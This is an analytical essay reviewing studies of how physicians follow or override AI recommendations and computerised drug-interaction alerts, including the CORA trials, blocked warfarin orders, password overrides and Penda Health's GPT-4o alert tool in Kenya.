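| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right on their own | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |

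Wrong answers from CORA lowered physicians' accuracy by about 18 points, and right answers raised it by about 16. Physicians gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted (35%), but only 6 of the 473 that it confirmed. Few of the 17 changes can therefore have been random second thoughts.

Even so, using CORA was clearly worthwhile on these questions, because it was right about 87.5% of the time. At these rates of gain and loss, it would have stopped helping only if it had been wrong on nearly half of the questions. The Lahore trials were close to that point, since half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors. A physician who copied all of CORA's answers would have done better than the average physician did with its help, so deferring to it was fairly reasonable on average. But that physician would also have been wrong on all 92 decisions where CORA was wrong.

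The sources strongly affected how the physicians responded. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. A convincing source also helped physicians correct their own mistakes. They switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it and 34% when they didn't.

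These physicians had to rate every source before giving a final answer, so in that sense they had checked. Many still took a passage about the right disease or drug as support for a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could have supported an incorrect answer. The problem resembles looking at information without taking it in, except that these physicians saw the passage and misjudged what it established.

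The effect of the sources is less certain than the size of the gap suggests, because the gap is based on 48 decisions and the researchers did not vary the quality of the sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more willing both to find CORA's sources convincing and to change their minds, which would explain some of the gap.

All but three of the physicians in the study had finished residency, and 20 had at least ten years of practice after it. Despite their expertise in the field, they often followed wrong advice. The study can't show whether they resisted it better than junior doctors would have, and 48 decisions are too few to divide by years of practice. It also didn't test AI training.

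### An AI label that patients' recoveries contradicted

CORA's users could draw on their knowledge of skin disease, but the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could rely only on patients' recoveries, because the disease and the drug were imaginary. In the first experiment, they favoured patients whom the AI had labelled "highly sensitive", although the drug worked equally well for everyone.

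The second experiment involved another 118 doctors, for a total of 223. This time the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

The doctors had enough evidence to do better, especially about the patients with the "low" label. The average doctor treated about 11 of these 30 patients and left 19 untreated. About eight of the treated patients and about 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered, so a doctor who kept count would have seen almost the same recovery rate in both groups. Doctors had less evidence about the "highly sensitive" patients because they followed the label and left only six or seven untreated, too few for a good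 comparison.

Not all of the error was due to the AI. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered, and doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients at close to 70. Many of them may have reported how often treated patients got better, without considering how many would have recovered without the drug. People can make that mistake without AI. The gap between doctors' ratings for the two kinds of patient, about 20 points in each experiment, is a better measure of the label's effect.

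In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how they gave out the drug. Radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice lower when told it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting its mistakes. A course that only makes doctors more sceptical of AI might therefore change their stated opinions of it more than their decisions.

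Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors have the same tendency as the internet users they had tested earlier, who also came to believe in the useless drug. The results support the claim that both groups have this tendency, but not that it is equally strong in both. The researchers told only the doctors that the classification came from an AI system, so a difference in how far the two groups followed the labels could be due to that instead of medical training.

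The experiments test medical qualification in general, not specialist knowledge or training in AI. Vinas and colleagues also allow for a more sympathetic explanation. Doctors learn to work within established classifications and not to overturn them because of a few patients, which is usually wise, and nobody had told these doctors that the AI was unproven. That could justify following the label at first, but it is a weaker excuse for the effectiveness ratings, which the doctors based on what they had seen in 60 patients. The researchers suggest doctors with clinical research experience might be more inclined to test a classification against results.

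### Harmful advice and notes from real consultations

In a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, 225 physicians read cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. They made harmful decisions much more often when the researchers had deliberately steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, and very few detected the manipulation. The physician Brian Hudes describes the study in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

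The low rate of detection is weaker evidence that doctors were misled than it may seem, because a doctor can reject a bad recommendation as an ordinary mistake without suspecting tampering. The doctors' decisions are better evidence. As Hudes describes it, the experiment compares two kinds of advice given to physicians. It does not compare specialists with other doctors, or doctors who had trained in AI with those who hadn't.

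All of these studies used written cases or imaginary patients. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying a language model's assessments. The researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish them. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

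The evidence is reassuring, but "compelling" seems too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors would have, a doctor who copied it would write much the same notes as one who thought for herself. Their notes would differ mainly when the chatbot was wrong, and if that happened in only a few consultations, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the difference. Researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients, but they could find consultations where the chatbot's assessment later proved wrong and check whether the doctor had made the same mistake.

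## Changing the alert instead of the doctor

The traffic lights in the second Lahore trial changed what physicians saw on the screen without changing their medical knowledge. Hospitals can likewise change ordinary alerts by blocking an order, making a warning harder to override or showing fewer warnings. If the same doctors then behave very differently, lack of knowledge was probably not the main reason they dismissed the earlier warnings.

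This reasoning has a weakness, because doctors can also learn from an alert, for example about a drug interaction they had never heard of. The most useful comparisons therefore give doctors the same message in a different form.

A change in prescribing also doesn't show that doctors thought about the alert, or that patients benefited. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and reports that almost all found some improvement in prescribing. But one found more surgical infections after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

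### Blocking the order

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin together with Septra, the antibiotic in the UCSF case, are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned doctors who prescribed both, but some doctors kept prescribing the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, begun in August 2006, of a near-absolute block on prescribing the two together. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, 95% of them residents, to either the block or the usual phone call.

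After 57% of the 194 blocked orders, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, this happened after 13.5% of 148 orders. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally knowledgeable about warfarin, so a difference in medical knowledge can't easily explain the 44-point gap.

However, the control group saw no warning on the screen, and a pharmacist may not have phoned within ten minutes. Some of the difference could therefore come from the warning rather than the block. The time limit also means that a doctor who gave up and ordered the drug again that afternoon would have counted as a success.

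The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end. The 55 clinicians who encountered it did so an average of three or four times each, which seems too few to form a habit of dismissing it. They may instead have learned how to get round it.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had held up treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders it affected. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether leaving the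 control group without it was ethical.

The wording of the alert may have contributed. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but only doctors ordering the antibiotic were told to contact the pharmacy in that case. Doctors ordering warfarin were told only to stop the antibiotic. They could still phone the pharmacist if a patient needed both drugs, but they had to think of that themselves.

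A block stops careless and carefully considered orders alike. It would have helped the resident at UCSF a great deal, but a specialist who had weighed the risk of bleeding against a dangerous infection would have lost time that her patient needed. Strom and Schinnar concede that they can't say whether the block did more good than harm without reviewing what happened to the patients who received both drugs. Strom told HCPLive in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A block would seldom stop a doctor who was right in that case, because an expert would rarely favour that prescription.

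### Phoning for a password

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan chose a less drastic obstacle. When a doctor there orders two drugs whose package inserts warn against combining them, she has to choose a reason for the override and phone a hospital pharmacist for a password that changes daily. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of these alerts.

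The log contained 1,449 alerts, but most were repeats for the same patient, drugs and doctor. The researchers merged the repeats, which left 170 alerts. Doctors overrode 111 of them (65.3%) and cancelled the order after the other 59.

Most doctors still went ahead when they had to stop and phone for a password, so they can't have missed the warning. Alert fatigue is also a poor explanation, because the hospital had about 550 doctors and recorded only 170 separate alerts in a year. This supports the view that many overrides are deliberate, at least for this kind of alert.

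The study doesn't show that the overrides were right. No reviewers judged them against stated criteria, and doctors nearly always gave their reason as "others", which Nasuhara and colleagues suspect was negligence. The researchers found no record of harm from the combinations in the patients' charts. That is mildly reassuring, but if 1% of such overrides caused harm, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in a sample of 111.

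We also can't be sure that the doctors discussed the drug interaction with the pharmacist. Nasuhara and colleagues write that doctors could continue only after receiving detailed reasons for the warning, but they later acknowledge that the system recorded the passwords and not the conversations. A busy doctor could have asked for the password and hung up without hearing the reasons.

The cancelled orders are just as hard to interpret. Doctors went ahead with a statin and a fibrate, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, 35 times and cancelled the order eight times. They went ahead with an iron supplement and albumin tannate seven times and cancelled ten times, although the researchers describe this pair as low-risk. Those doctors may have changed their minds, or they may have decided that the second drug wasn't worth a phone call. An obstacle discourages the orders that doctors care least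 about, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones.

Some doctors also clicked "cancel" thinking this would dismiss the alert. When they found they had cancelled the order, they entered it again and phoned for the password. Others cancelled on purpose, thought about it and then reordered the same drugs. A simple count of cancelled orders would have recorded both groups as heeding the alert.

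The study has no figures from before the password, so we don't know how much difference the password made. It also has no information on the doctors' experience or specialty. If specialists made most of the overrides, the case for expert judgement would be stronger.

### Ranking alerts and removing some of them

A hospital can also make serious warnings look different from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe alerts. The other did not vary its alerts by severity.

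| | Ranked by severity | Unranked |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

*Share of alerts that clinicians accepted, from Paterno and colleagues, based on 71,350 alerts in 2004–2005.*

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure doctors' judgement, because they could not override a block. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since doctors could presumably override them and still accepted nearly three times as many at the hospital with ranking. The doctors there may have paid more attention because the display separated serious alerts from minor ones. But this was not a randomised trial, and the hospitals may have differed in their patients, staff or other software.

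Doctors at the hospital without ranking also accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They must have been responding to something other than how the alerts were displayed, most likely the drugs named in them. So they seem to have used some of their knowledge even when the software didn't help them decide which alerts mattered, though they still overrode two thirds of the most severe ones.

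Ranking alerts by severity helps only if the rankings are accurate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as "very severe". Half of the alerts concerned a single combination of two blood thinners. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw a reason to make a recommendation in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that most of the "very severe" alerts did not call for a change. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. They were evidently willing to take advice when someone had first picked out the cases where it mattered, though they may also find it harder to refuse a colleague than to override an alert.

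The simplest change is to show fewer alerts. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, a hospital in Baltimore, clinicians had cancelled only 4% of orders that triggered a single warning. In January 2014, the hospital switched off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% of those that remained after it.

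Even this small rise may not reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the average from 2.1% to 3.9% without any clinician behaving differently. The researchers could not separate the two kinds of alert in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that the acceptance rate for severe alerts alone might not have changed.

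Warnings about duplicate drugs are a better test because the hospital did not change the rules for them. Doctors accepted 7.7% of these warnings both before and after the change, but that share should have risen if seeing fewer alerts makes doctors pay more attention to the rest. Acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly, from 21.4% to 17.9%.

The reduction may have been too small. In the experiment by Baysari's team, students who had seen alerts on 10% of their orders kept later alerts open longer than students who had seen them on 50% or 80%. Bayview's clinicians still saw alerts on 16% of orders. The remaining alerts were also mostly unhelpful. More than three quarters of the single alerts after the change were duplicate warnings, which appeared even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day. Doctors who have learned that most alerts are useless have little reason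 to change their minds if they see fewer alerts but most are still useless.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, tried to improve both the alerts and the way staff used them. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check each part of a patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red shows a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it.

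*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the model checked the records without displaying anything, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. They counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last check of any part of the record was still red.

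At first, the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended in red, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers found that the red alerts were generally of high quality, so poor advice was not an obvious explanation.

Penda then sped up the software, which had often responded only after the clinician had moved on. It also began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and managers told each clinician how her rate of visits left in red compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

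Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

*Relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, compared with those without it, from Korom and colleagues.*

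In the later period, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14 and a diagnostic error in about one in 18. The first-month reductions in both kinds of error could have been due to chance. The differences between the two periods could also have been due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

The clinicians can't have learned much medicine in seven weeks, so the fall in visits left in red is good evidence that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, though it may have played some part. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid a red alert.

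Penda introduced faster software and coaching at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters for judging expertise, because a clinician whose alert appears after the patient has left for the pharmacy isn't ignoring it in the same sense as one who closes it unread. Korom and colleagues note that clinicians may end a visit with the alert still red because they did not see it, did not read it or decided against it. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers don't know whether the clinician saw them.

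Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and funded the study.

### Clearing an alert and weighing it

When managers rank staff by how many alerts they clear, staff have a reason to clear even the wrong ones. One clinician complained that the tool marked her red for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Her decision was sound, but she could have ranked higher by changing it.

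Clinicians can also meet the software's criteria by writing more. Those with the tool wrote longer notes, and the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20% when language models rated the visits, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may partly have been meeting a language model's standards rather than a physician's. The improvement was probably real, since the physicians also found fewer errors, but they too judged the visits from the written record.

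Visit lengths give some sign that clinicians thought about the alerts. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was greatest when the model had checked the record many times. However, longer notes also take more time to type, which may explain part of the difference.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same tool. The trial randomised 103 clinicians between April and July 2025, with no added incentives to use the tool. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

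The reviewers judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Reviewers usually judged a much smaller share of hospital drug alert overrides unjustified, probably because far fewer of those alerts were worth heeding. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following some of the advice, even if every complete refusal was unjustified. Since little of the advice was bad, most of these clinicians had probably acted on part of it and left out something important. They can't have dismissed the alerts unread, but they could have read only one line of a recommendation and acted on that.

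The reviewers may have judged the clinicians too harshly, because they saw the model's advice and could have been influenced by it just as the clinicians could. They also did not see the patients.

Clinicians with the tool again produced better records, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the software let them copy its suggestions into the record, so we can't tell whether the clinician or the software came up with a better plan. Patients did about equally well, with treatment failing for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues recorded too few treatment failures to rule out a modest benefit.

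A clinician's next action can show more clearly that she weighed an alert. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, who works at Penda, described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri knew how to examine a heart and recognised what she heard, but she said that without the alert she would have sent the boy home. She also said that the advice is helpful only about half the time, so she presumably has to judge each time whether it is useful.

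Njeri and most of the tool's other users are clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. They see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. The practical lessons probably apply to physicians too, who are also likely to miss an alert that arrives too late and to respond when a colleague shows them that they ignore more alerts than others do. But the benefit may be smaller, because physicians should make fewer of the errors that the tool catches. More of its red alerts would then be unnecessary, and more of the physicians' refusals justified. A hospital that ranked its specialists by how many alerts they left in red could therefore penalise good judgement more often than Penda did.
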